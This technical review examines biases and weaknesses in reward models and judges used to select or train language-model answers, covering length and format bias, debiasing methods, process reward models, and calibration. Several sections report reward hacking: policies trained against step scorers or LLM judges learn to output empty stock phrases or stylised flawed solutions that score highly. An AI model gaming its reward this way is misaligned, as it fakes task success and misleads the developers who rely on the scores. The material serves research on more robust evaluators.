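Suppose 30% of a policy's answers are correct and 10% contain a list, and the two are unrelated. The selector recognises correct answers perfectly, but gives a list more weight than correctness. It ranks correct answers with lists first, wrong answers with lists second, plain correct answers third and plain wrong answers last. Best-of-N then succeeds if the sample contains a correct answer with a list, or if it contains no lists and at least one correct answer:

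accuracy = (1 − 0.97^N) + (0.90^N − 0.63^N)

This gives 64% at N = 6, 57% at N = 16 and 95% at N = 100, whereas a selector that ignored lists would reach 88%, 99.7% and almost 100%. The gap is largest at moderate N, when the sample probably contains a wrong answer with a list but may not contain a correct answer with one. If the policy rarely used lists in correct answers, accuracy would take far more samples to recover.

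Length bias had a much smaller measured effect in real selection. Fein and colleagues had their five selectors choose among 64 answers to each GSM8K question, and correcting for length raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. The scores were only weakly related to length before the correction, and a policy's own answers to one question probably differ much less in length than a short solution and a padded one do. The effect could be larger for a developer who mixes answers from terse and wordy policies.

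### Correcting the scores

The simplest remedy is a length penalty, which replaces the score r with r − α·length, where α is the penalty per character or token. Shinoda and colleagues used α = 0.001 per character, so an extra 1,000 characters lowered the score by one point. A fixed α applies the same correction to every selector, though some may overrate length more than others. A selector that already marks down padding would become worse.

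Huang and colleagues (2024) proposed estimating the correction from the selector's own scores. Their method uses local regression on a large set of scored answers to estimate the average score at each length, then subtracts that average from each answer's score. Shinoda and colleagues compared both methods with their own. It finds the neurons in the selector whose activity most closely follows one of five surface features, including length, bold type and exclamation marks, and fixes each neuron at its median value when the selector scores an answer. The table gives the results on RM-Bench.

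| Selector and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, none | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX, regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, neurons | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |
| GRM, none | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM, length penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
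| GRM, regression | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| GRM, neurons | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% |

The regression evened out GRM's results but reversed FsfairX's bias. After the correction, FsfairX scored 20 points higher when the correct answer was the plainer one. Its overall accuracy did not reflect this, because it averages the three splits and the gain on Hard cancelled the loss on Easy. The neuron method avoided this trade-off mainly by changing very little. It moved accuracy on Hard by at most two points and made FsfairX slightly worse there.

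Fein and colleagues also correct the selector at inference, but remove a single direction from its internal activations. They average the activations for padded correct solutions, subtract the average for short correct ones, and scale the difference to length 1. This gives a direction p. When the selector scores a new answer with activations h, they replace h with

h − (p·h)·p

which removes whatever part of h lies along p. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, this cut the gap between short and padded solutions from 25 points to 6. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% across the five selectors, with the largest loss among the recent ones, 1.9 points, in AllenAI-Llama-8B.

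That correction raised the scores of long answers to offset the penalty on padding. As a side effect, the correlation between AllenAI-Llama-8B's scores and answer length on RewardBench 2 rose from 0.37 to 0.44. For the open-ended AlpacaEval prompts, the researchers estimated a new direction from answers to similar prompts. One correction therefore seems unlikely to suit every kind of question.

### Changing how the selector is trained

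Zhang and colleagues tried to remove the bias by deleting every training pair that contained bold type or a list. Formatted answers are so common that this discarded 57% of the data. The selector became neutral about format but lost accuracy in all four categories of RewardBench.

Adding balanced pairs keeps the data but corrects only the biases that the developer thought of. OffsetBias, for example, is FsfairX trained further on pairs designed to counter several biases, but not format bias. Its preference for bold fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

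A two-headed reward model learns two scores at once, one for quality and one for format. Zhang and colleagues train the sum of the two on the usual preference pairs, so that together they predict the choices. A second loss term pushes the quality score towards zero correlation with the number of bold words or list items, and pushes the format score towards a high one. After training, the developer keeps only the quality score. (The paper's text names the format score at this point, apparently by mistake.)

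The first version of this method removed the preference for bold but lowered accuracy in RewardBench's Chat category from 98.3% to 84.2%. Fewer than 2% of answers contained bold type, so many training batches had none, and the correlation became unstable. The researchers then grouped the pairs with formatting together and skipped the extra term for the other batches, which brought Chat accuracy back to 98.0%.

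Li and colleagues train a small classifier alongside the selector to identify, from the selector's internal activations, which of two answers has the surface feature. They train the selector to predict the preferences while keeping its activations from revealing this. The table compares the three approaches on the format test and on RewardBench, excluding test pairs that bold type or lists might have influenced.

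| Training method | Prefers bold | Prefers list | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Two heads | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |
| Classifier | 51.2% | 52.0% | 93.0% | 80.1% | 89.6% | 92.2% |

Format bias can therefore be removed with a modest trade-off, at least in 8-billion-parameter selectors and for features that a program can count. Length bias has been harder to remove. Li and colleagues' method reduced the correlation between score and length on RM-Bench only from 0.53 to 0.47, though some of the remaining correlation may reflect real differences in quality.

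### Does removing one bias strengthen another?

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that correcting one surface preference can shift optimisation pressure onto another. Length, confidence and flattery are partly related to quality and to one another. If a developer removes length from the score, a policy can still raise its reward through confidence or flattery.

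Removing a selector's preference for long answers could make it choose more confident ones. Suppose that length and expressed confidence are normally distributed among a policy's answers, with a correlation of −0.5, and that the selector gives one point per standard deviation of each. Best-of-10 then returns answers that are on average 0.77 standard deviations above the policy's mean in both length and confidence. If the developer removes the points for length, the chosen answers average 0.77 standard deviations below the mean in length and 1.54 above it in confidence. Confidence rises because the selector no longer favors long answers, which tend to be more hedged.

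The direct evidence for this effect comes from a training experiment. Lamparth and colleagues used a standard reinforcement learning method to train a policy with 3 billion parameters against Skywork-Llama-8B, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens, with four runs per setting. With the 8-point penalty rather than none, average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, while the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%. Confidence also became a poorer guide to correctness, as the chance that a correct answer carried higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%.

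Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their levels from before training, so the penalty caused the change. Skywork-Llama-8B also rewards confidence. In Fein and colleagues' tests, its accuracy fell by 27 points on average when the correct answer opened with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

It is less clear how much of the damage comes from substitution. Shorter answers have less room for hedges and for working things out, so a length penalty could make answers more confident and less accurate even if the selector's score depended on neither quality. Training on the length penalty alone, without the selector's score, would help separate the two explanations. Flattery did not change significantly, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. The experiment used only one policy and one selector.

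The paper's evidence from selection shows only overcorrection. Lamparth and colleagues tested the regression method and the direction-removal method with best-of-N on five selectors. On AlpacaEval, the regression reduced the pooled correlation with length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, it left all four recent selectors preferring shorter answers, and for three of them this preference was stronger than their original length bias. On GSM8K, it lowered one selector's best-of-N accuracy by 3.6 points. The researchers did not measure whether the chosen answers had also become more confident or more flattering, so substitution in best-of-N remains a prediction.

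OffsetBias hints that a selector's own scores can shift in this way, since its preference for lists grew while its preference for bold shrank. Li and colleagues' results point the other way. Training a selector to ignore both length and a flattering opening phrase reduced both biases compared with standard training, although each fell less than when they targeted it alone.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish a successful correction from substitution or overcorrection, even if the true quality of every answer is known. They construct four policies for which the same selector and correction give identical test results but different outcomes after optimisation. Such tests can therefore mislead, but the proof doesn't establish how often they do. They also surveyed 30 published works on correcting these biases and found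 that none reported enough to rule out substitution, though many of the corrections may still have worked.

They advise examining the answers produced by optimisation, from at least two different policies, and tracking other surface features as well as the corrected one. For best-of-N, this takes little extra compute, because a developer can run the selection with and without the correction on the same samples and compare the accuracy, length, formatting and expressed confidence of the chosen answers.

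## Do selectors that score reasoning steps check the reasoning?

Selectors that score reasoning steps only partly check the reasoning. The process reward models that researchers have examined are not very sensitive to wording, unlike many selectors trained on preferences. But they fail to detect many errors, and some give high scores to text that contains no reasoning.

A selector trained on correctness is less likely to favour length or lists, since neither makes a step correct, but it can still learn shortcuts. Correct solutions tend to be fluent and follow familiar patterns, so a selector can do well on its training data by recognising these traits. Researchers change a solution's style and its logic separately to find out how much of the score depends on such recognition.

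### Changing the style or the logic

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested two process reward models of 7 billion parameters on edited solutions. GPT-4o edited worked solutions, or the questions that went with them, in eight ways. Four of the edits left the reasoning intact, and the other four damaged it or cut its link to the question. GPT-4o then checked the edits, and the researchers inspected by hand those that had moved a score by more than 0.5. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, so the researchers used its score for the last step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM looks for the first wrong step, so they used its lowest step score. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

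| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Solution made terser | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Sentences reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Unfounded assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Question swapped for an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

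Style changes barely affected either model's scores. Damaged reasoning lowered the scores unevenly, which the averages don't fully show. Adding an unfounded assumption to a solution often lowered Qwen's score by a full point, but in many other cases hardly changed it.

Some of these misses are more serious than others. The paper's example of an unfounded assumption adds a clause to a remainder calculation, supposing that two numbers are both greater than 20. This may leave the arithmetic correct, so a mild penalty could be reasonable. A swapped question is a clearer test, because a solution about a man's walk to work can't answer a question about the length of a rope. The averages also depend on the starting scores, since a solution that began at 0.2 can't lose more than 0.2.

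The main text and the appendix give conflicting results for swapped questions. According to the main text, Skywork reliably penalised them, typically by about 0.8, while Qwen largely missed them. The appendix table, which is the source of the figures above, shows a larger average score drop for Qwen. Either way, neither model caught every swapped question. Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining the two models because they fail on different attacks, but that argument relies partly on these conflicting results.

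### How much does the question matter?

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested whether selectors need the question. They removed the question, swapped it for another or changed its numbers, and in other trials cut half of the solution's steps. They then repeated best-of-N with some of the altered inputs. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of mathematical problems. The Skywork selector chose among 16 answers from a 7-billion-parameter mathematical policy, and the two Llama selectors chose among 8 answers from a weak 1-billion-parameter policy.

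| What the selector received | Skywork process model, 1.5 billion | Llama outcome model, 8 billion | Llama process model, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selector used | 64.4% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Solution without the question | 66.1% | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| First half of the steps missing | 65.5% | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Second half of the steps missing | 64.6% | 32.6% | 29.7% |
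| Solution with another question | 65.4% | 24.0% | 23.2% |

When the selectors weren't shown the question, they still provided 71% to 81% of their usual benefit. When given the wrong question, both Llama selectors did slightly worse than using no selector. The Skywork results are harder to interpret because that selector normally improved accuracy by only about two points.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the selectors judge whether a solution is consistent, and don't verify that its reasoning follows from the problem. But changing the numbers in the question moved the scores more than the other two changes did, especially on GSM8K, which supports a more favourable reading. A selector that compared each solution with its question should react this way, since new numbers usually make a right solution wrong. The researchers also measured only the size of each change in score, so a fall in a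 right solution's score would count the same as a rise in a wrong one's.

The results without the question are more troubling. A selector can check arithmetic without seeing the question, and many solutions restate the facts they need, but it cannot catch a misreading of the question. In the cable problem, answer B is wrong only because it ignores the word "each", so the mistake is not visible without the question. A selector that scores solutions almost the same way with and without the question probably misses many such errors.

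### Training labels that depend on the final answer

Many step scorers learn from sampled continuations, as in *Math-Shepherd*. Its "hard" rule labels a step correct if at least one of eight attempts to continue from it reaches the right answer. If a step contains a mistake that the policy repairs in 10% of attempts, at least one of the eight will succeed 57% of the time (1 − 0.9^8), so the wrong step will usually be labeled correct. If a step is sound but the problem is so hard that only 5% of attempts succeed, all eight will fail 66% of the time (0.95^8), and the step will be labeled wrong. *SCAN* (2025) identifies this noise and the computing cost as the method's two main problems.

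Zhang and colleagues, of the Qwen team, measured the effect by training selectors on labels from three sources. They tested each selector with best-of-8 and on ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people marked the first wrong step. The ProcessBench score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones.

| Source of the labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
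|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A 72-billion-parameter language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The selectors rank in opposite orders on the two tests. They differ by at most one point in best-of-8 but by much more in finding errors. On Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench, the selector trained on continuations passed 54% of sound solutions, while the one trained on human labels passed 86%. That fits the arithmetic above, because hard problems produce many sound steps from which no attempt succeeds. Requiring more than one success before labelling a step correct made the results worse on both tests, presumably because it mislabelled even more sound steps.

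Best-of-N counts only final answers, so it doesn't reveal poor step checking. Suppose one answer to the cable problem leaves out the discount, so the three services cost 30 dollars, and then subtracts wrongly and gets 34, the correct number. A selector that checks steps will mark this answer down. If the other seven answers all end in a wrong number, a selector that overlooks both mistakes will score better on best-of-8 than one that catches them. Developers who keep whichever version scores highest on best-of-N will therefore tend to end up with selectors that judge the final answer.

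Zhang and colleagues checked a 7-billion-parameter policy's right answers by hand and found flawed steps in a substantial share of them, with a larger share on harder problems. ProcessBench includes 259 solutions to Omni-MATH problems that reach the right answer despite a flawed step. A selector trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels located the error in 1.2% of them, while the same base model trained on human labels located it in 28.2%.

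The position of the lowest step score gives weaker evidence of the same drift. Four open selectors, including Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model, gave more than 40% of solutions their lowest score at the final step, which usually contains the answer. If a developer ranks solutions by the minimum or product of their step scores, that step strongly influences the ranking. But a value model that works properly can also produce this pattern, because its estimate should be lowest at the end of a solution that has just given a wrong answer.

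Human labels don't solve the whole problem, because "correct" labels can outnumber "incorrect" ones even in solutions that fail. A failed solution often has several sound steps before its first mistake. According to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), this imbalance is partly why selectors give high scores to plausible but wrong steps, and generative step scorers have the same fault. If nine in ten training steps are correct, a selector that can't judge a particular step at all minimises its training loss by scoring it 0.9.

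Zhang and colleagues reduced the noise by keeping a solution for training only if the continuations and the judge placed the first error at the same step. About 40% passed, and a selector trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. They applied the filter to a larger dataset to build Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and located the error in 56% of the Omni-MATH solutions with right answers and wrong steps. It also beat majority voting at best-of-8, by 67.6% to 66.2%, so better step checking didn't have to lower accuracy. This is the Qwen model that Tiwari and colleagues tested a year later.

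### What policies learned from step scores

Although the Qwen selector was good at finding errors, it was a poor training reward. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME24, using only the selector's score as the reward. The training method, group relative policy optimisation, samples several answers to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The policy now answered every problem with only the same sentence, which said it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mistake, so a selector that checks only for mistakes would not lower its score.

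A second policy, trained against the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork selector, learned to write elaborate but flawed solutions. Its reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while its accuracy peaked at 3–4%. To find out how much of the gain in reward came from style, the researchers reworded its solutions to problems from the next year's contest, AIME25, without changing the mathematics.

| Solutions scored | Average score |
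|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that, or 43%. The paper's claim that 43% of reward gains are stylistic comes from this result, so it applies only to one policy and one selector. The remaining 57% isn't evidence of better reasoning, since accuracy stayed close to zero. The policy may also have learned to imitate the order and outline of solutions, which rewording can leave in place.

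The drop is also much larger than the earlier tests suggest, since rewording ordinary solutions lowered the larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 on average. The difference in model size may explain part of the gap, but training probably also taught the policy to use phrases that the selector overrates and that ordinary solutions rarely contain. A selector can therefore seem unaffected by wording until a policy has been optimised against it. In a separate test, text optimised directly against the small Skywork model greatly raised its scores for flawed solutions, while the two larger selectors were mostly resistant.

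The training runs used a small policy and very few problems. The policy could solve hardly any AIME problems before training, so there were few right answers to reinforce, and even a perfect selector might not have raised accuracy much. Tiwari and colleagues report no run that used an exact answer check as the reward, which would have helped settle this. Their experiment shows that a policy can earn high step scores without solving problems, but a stronger policy that often found right answers might learn something different from the same selectors.

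### Generative selectors

A generative selector can accept an empty answer even when it is given the correct one, although writing out an assessment ought to make its verdict depend more closely on the answer's content.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run failed. Their judge, the general language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was given the question, the policy's response and the correct answer, and only had to decide whether the response matched the answer. During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens of stock opening phrases with no solution, and the judge kept accepting them. The policy had collapsed in much the same way as the one trained against Qwen's step scorer.

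The researchers then tested ten existing judges on five sets of problems, using ten responses without content (one was blank). On average, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted 67% of these responses, GPT-4o 15%, Claude 4 12% and OpenAI's o1 6%. Yet Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct agreed closely with people on ordinary responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). A developer who tested it only on ordinary responses would have had little reason to distrust it. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for newer models.

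Asking the judge to reason before its verdict, and taking a majority of five verdicts, lowered the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's acceptance rate from 67% to 51% but raised the 7-billion-parameter version's rate from 13% to 40%. Hiding the question worked better for mathematics, cutting the larger model's rate on GSM8K from 88% to zero. A judge that sees the question may solve it, find that the supplied answer is right, and approve that answer instead of the response, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

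Retraining almost eliminated the problem. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 0.1% of the empty responses, none of which had appeared in its training data, and its agreement with people remained high, at 0.90. They caution that phrases later in a solution, such as a show of double-checking, might also mislead judges, and leave this for future work.

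A generative selector can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, had several models choose the better of two answers and compared their critiques with those of human annotators. Among correct verdicts, the critique was counted as flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a selector with 7 billion parameters. With only two options, a guess is right half the time, so a correct verdict is weak evidence of a sound critique. These figures may be too high, because a critique counted as flawed if it had too little in common with the annotator's, even if it made a valid point the annotator had left out.

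Wang and colleagues found very few mathematical solutions with a right answer but invalid reasoning, because a numerical answer is much harder to guess than one of two options. This seems to conflict with the Qwen team's hand checks. The likely reason is that Wang's group used MATH500, while the Qwen team found the most flawed solutions on harder problem sets.

A selector's poor reasons matter most when a developer trains a policy against it. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that agreement between a selector's reasons and reference reasons helped predict how well such training would turn out, beyond what the accuracy of its verdicts predicted.

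One remedy is to reward the selector for its reasons during its own training. Under Wang and colleagues' rule, a wrong verdict earns 0 and a right one earns 1, plus up to 1 more if its critique is close to the annotator's. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which multiplies the reward for the verdict by a score for how well the selector's list of reasons matches a person's, so a right verdict with no matching reason earns nothing. Wang's group found that their rule produced more accurate selectors than training on verdicts alone. But human critiques are expensive, so the group also trained a second model to predict the reward for examples without them. That model has to be updated as the selector changes, and its errors become part of the reward.

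### What would count as checking?

Suppose that, in the cable problem, Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost 10 dollars together instead of 10 dollars each. The bundle would then cost 8 dollars and Tim would save 42 dollars a month, so answer B would be right and answer A wrong. A selector that checks the reasoning should reverse its ranking of the two. The style of the answers can't explain a reversal, because only the question has changed. Xu's and Tiwari's groups changed the numbers in questions, but they measured how much a solution's score changed. They didn't test whether an answer made correct by the new numbers would score higher than the one made wrong.

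A selector that checks reasoning should also locate a mistake when the rest of the solution is consistent with it. To test this, a developer could change one number in a correct solution and carry the change through every later step, so the text stays fluent and coherent. The score should drop at the altered step, even if a second mistake restores the right final answer.

Besides finding mistakes, a selector must give low scores to answers that make no progress. The Qwen selector, for example, gave a perfect score to an empty opening sentence. Developers can easily test for this before training begins, using blank, truncated and evasive answers. The hardest test is to train a policy against the selector and track the policy's accuracy with exact checks. If the selector checks the reasoning, a policy that can solve some of the problems should keep raising its score only by solving more of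 them.

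## Can a selector's scores be trusted on unfamiliar problems?

On unfamiliar problems, a selector's ranking of answers is often more reliable than its scores. A selector may give 0.9 to partial answers that succeed only 20% of the time and still rank the better of two answers higher. Best-of-N needs only the ranking, but a developer who uses the scores to decide how many answers to draw, or whether to return an answer at all, needs accurate probabilities.

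### Measuring calibration

A selector is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it scores near 0.7 are correct, and likewise for every other score. Suppose a selector gives 0.9 to five answers, three of which are correct, and 0.5 to five others, one of which is correct. Its scores are too high for both groups, since only 60% of the first and 20% of the second are correct.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between score and outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Here it is

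(3 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9² + 5 × 0.5²) / 10 = 0.29

Expected calibration error (ECE) is calculated by sorting the answers into bins by score and finding the gap between the average score and the share of correct answers in each bin. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Here it is ½ × |0.9 − 0.6| + ½ × |0.5 − 0.2| = 0.30. The table shows what happens if the selector gives the same two groups other scores.

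| Scores for the two groups | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 |

The scores in the second row are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score is above zero because they don't show which answers in each group are correct. In the third row, the selector gives every answer the overall average as its score. Its ECE is also zero, although its scores don't distinguish between any of the answers.

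### One score for two policies

Problems can be unfamiliar to a selector because they are harder than those in its training data. The answers can also be unfamiliar, because a different policy writes them or because they have a different style, such as the long solutions of reasoning models, which often backtrack. These changes tend to occur together, since developers usually try stronger policies on harder problems.

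A change of policy can make a score wrong even if the selector analyzes the problem perfectly. Suppose a partial answer has reduced a problem to a quadratic equation, which a strong policy solves 90% of the time and a weak one 30% of the time. The selector receives the problem and the partial answer but isn't told which policy will finish it, so it must give the same score for both. That score will be wrong by at least 0.3 for one of them.

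For a search that returns one completion, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) defines the ideal score of a partial answer relative to a specified policy that completes it.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error of a score r into two parts:

r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

Here q₁ is the chance of success for the policy that produced the selector's training labels, and q₂ is the chance for the current policy. If r = 0.95, q₁ = 0.9 and q₂ = 0.3, the total error is 0.65. Of this, 0.05 comes from the selector and 0.60 from the change of policy, and better training can reduce only the selector's 0.05.

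One experiment tested a selector's scores on mathematical problems with images. When the labelling policy finished the answers, the selector's errors were centred on zero for familiar problems and were much larger for an unfamiliar set of geometry problems. When a weaker policy with 2 billion parameters finished the answers, the scores were too high on average even for familiar problems, and more so for unfamiliar ones. This last case differs from the first in both the problems and the policy, so comparing the two doesn't show how much each change contributed.

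### How far the scores were off in mathematics

Park and colleagues measured the same overestimation for six policies. Each policy wrote eight solutions to every problem. The researchers cut each solution after every step and had the same policy write eight continuations from each cut. They estimated the true chance of success from each cut as the share of continuations that reached the right answer. This estimate is rough for any one partial answer (if the true chance is 0.5, the typical error is 0.18), but averaging over many partial answers cancels out much of the noise.

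The table shows the ECE of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a step scorer, before and after the correction described below. Accuracy is the share of problems the policy solves in a single attempt. AIME here means the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025.

| Policy | MATH500 accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | AIME accuracy | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.4% | 0.24 | 0.004 |
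| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.24 | 0.15 | 2.7% | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.16 | 0.14 | 9.3% | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 8.9% | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 0.13 | 0.09 | 7.8% | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.11 | 0.09 | 14.1% | 0.51 | 0.07 |

Overestimation was worse on AIME for five of the six policies. Park and colleagues also conclude that it was worse for weaker policies. The MATH500 figures support this, but on AIME the ECE rises from the weakest policy to the strongest. Giving every bin equal weight restores the expected order, with 0.49 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.37 for R1-Qwen-7B. The ECE probably rises because the weak policy's work seldom received high scores, although those scores were almost always wrong, while the R1 models' work received high scores much more often. The R1 models are reasoning models, so their unfamiliar style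 may have contributed, but the experiment can't separate the effect of style from that of ability.

Part of the selector's apparent overconfidence comes from treating its scores as chances of success, when the Qwen team trained it to find wrong steps. Even a perfect judge of steps would look badly overconfident in this test, because it would score a correct first step on an AIME problem close to 1 even if the policy was likely to fail later.

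Math-Shepherd's selector was trained to predict success, using labels that came from continuations. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) tested it and Qwen's selector on AIME with the same six policies. The average ECE was 0.35 for Math-Shepherd's selector and 0.66 for Qwen's. The difference in purpose may therefore explain much of the Qwen selector's error, but Math-Shepherd's selector was still poorly calibrated. Ma and colleagues' uncorrected figures for the Qwen selector are higher than Park's for every policy, so comparisons within either paper are safer than comparisons between them.

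### Correcting the scores

Park and colleagues corrected the scores by training the selector further on 500 MATH problems, with the policy's own success rates as targets. The retrained selector gives three estimates instead of one, for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate. The true rate should fall below the 10% estimate in one case out of ten. Quantile regression learns such estimates with a lopsided loss. For a quantile β, an estimate r and a measured success rate p, it is

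loss = β · max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) · max(0, r − p)

With β = 0.1, an estimate that is 0.2 too high has a loss of 0.18, and one that is 0.2 too low has a loss of only 0.02. Training therefore lowers r until overestimates are rare. With β = 0.5, the two errors have the same loss, so training produces the median estimate used in the table.

Standard methods such as temperature scaling and isotonic regression use a fixed rule to convert each score to a new one. They helped with weak policies, which the selector overrated almost everywhere, but did poorly on AIME. If a score of 0.9 means an 85% chance of success on ordinary problems and 15% on AIME, no rule that uses only the score can be accurate for both. The retrained selector can also use the problem and the steps.

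The corrected figures for AIME are less impressive than they look, because Llama-3.2-1B solves so few of these problems that a selector could match the corrected ECE of 0.004 by scoring every partial answer close to zero. The correction is also specific to one policy, so a developer who changes policies needs a new set of continuations.

Quantile regression has two further drawbacks. The developer must choose the quantiles before training, and because the model learns each one separately, its estimate for the 60% quantile can fall below its estimate for the 50% quantile. Ma and colleagues avoid both problems with optimal transport, a mathematical theory of how to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. For quantities on a single line, the optimal map never reverses their order. Their networks learn such a map from the selector's scores to success rates and adjust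 it using the selector's internal activations. This produces a full curve of quantiles that cannot cross. The table gives the average change in ECE across the six policies, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Selector | MATH500, optimal transport | MATH500, quantile regression | AIME, optimal transport | AIME, quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | −69.5% | −47.1% | −51.6% | −25.2% |
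| ReasonEval-7B | −25.7% | −22.7% | −32.5% | −19.5% |
| Math-Shepherd, 7 billion | −9.0% | +1.2% | +48.4% | +56.3% |

Optimal transport helped most with the Qwen selector, but it made Math-Shepherd's selector much worse calibrated on AIME, where the ECE for R1-Llama-8B rose from 0.22 to 0.54. The cause seems more likely to be a limitation that Ma and colleagues name, sensitivity to differences between the training and test problems. Both corrections learned from MATH problems, and a correction can fail on unfamiliar problems just as a selector can. Ma and colleagues also suggest that calibration suffers when the underlying selector ranks answers unreliably. That doesn't fit this case well, because in Park's tests Math-Shepherd's selector was about as good as Qwen's at choosing among 64 answers to AIME problems.

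The comparison with quantile regression is also weaker than it appears, because Ma and colleagues built their own version, a single layer on top of stored activations, whereas Park's group retrained parts of the selector. On AIME, the ECE was 0.10 or less for every policy with Park's version, but 0.30 or more for five of the six with optimal transport. The MATH500 results also include problems that Ma and colleagues used for training.

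Qiao and colleagues take a more pessimistic approach, training several selectors and averaging their scores, with more weight on selectors that fit held-out data well and on those that give low scores. This counteracts overestimation when the policy is weaker than the one that produced the labels. If the policy is stronger, the selector may already underestimate its chances of success, and lowering the scores could make them less accurate.

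### How many answers to draw

Accurate probabilities are most directly useful for setting a budget. If each answer has a chance p of being correct, the chance that N independent answers are all wrong is (1 − p)^N. To have at least one correct answer with probability C, a developer needs

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

rounded up. For C = 0.95 and a predicted p of 0.5, this gives 5 answers. If the true p is 0.1, the developer needs 29, and 5 will include a correct one only 41% of the time. Even the right N guarantees only coverage, because the selector still has to find the correct answer.

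A prediction that is right on average can also give too small a budget. Suppose half the problems that the selector scores at 0.5 have p = 0.9 and the other half have p = 0.1. The score is perfectly calibrated, but 5 answers include a correct one only about 70% of the time, because the hard half needs many more. Park and colleagues therefore put the 10% quantile into the formula. Ma and colleagues instead average the chance of success over all the quantiles and increase N until that average reaches C, which would give 22 answers in this example.

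Park and colleagues tested the method with at most 64 answers per problem and C = 0.99. They set the budget from the problem alone, so the uncorrected selector gave all six policies the same budget. That budget averaged about one answer per problem on MATH500, which left almost nothing to choose from.

| Policy, on MATH500 | One answer | All 64 answers | Corrected budget | Answers drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
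| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 46.2% | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 62.2% | 23 |
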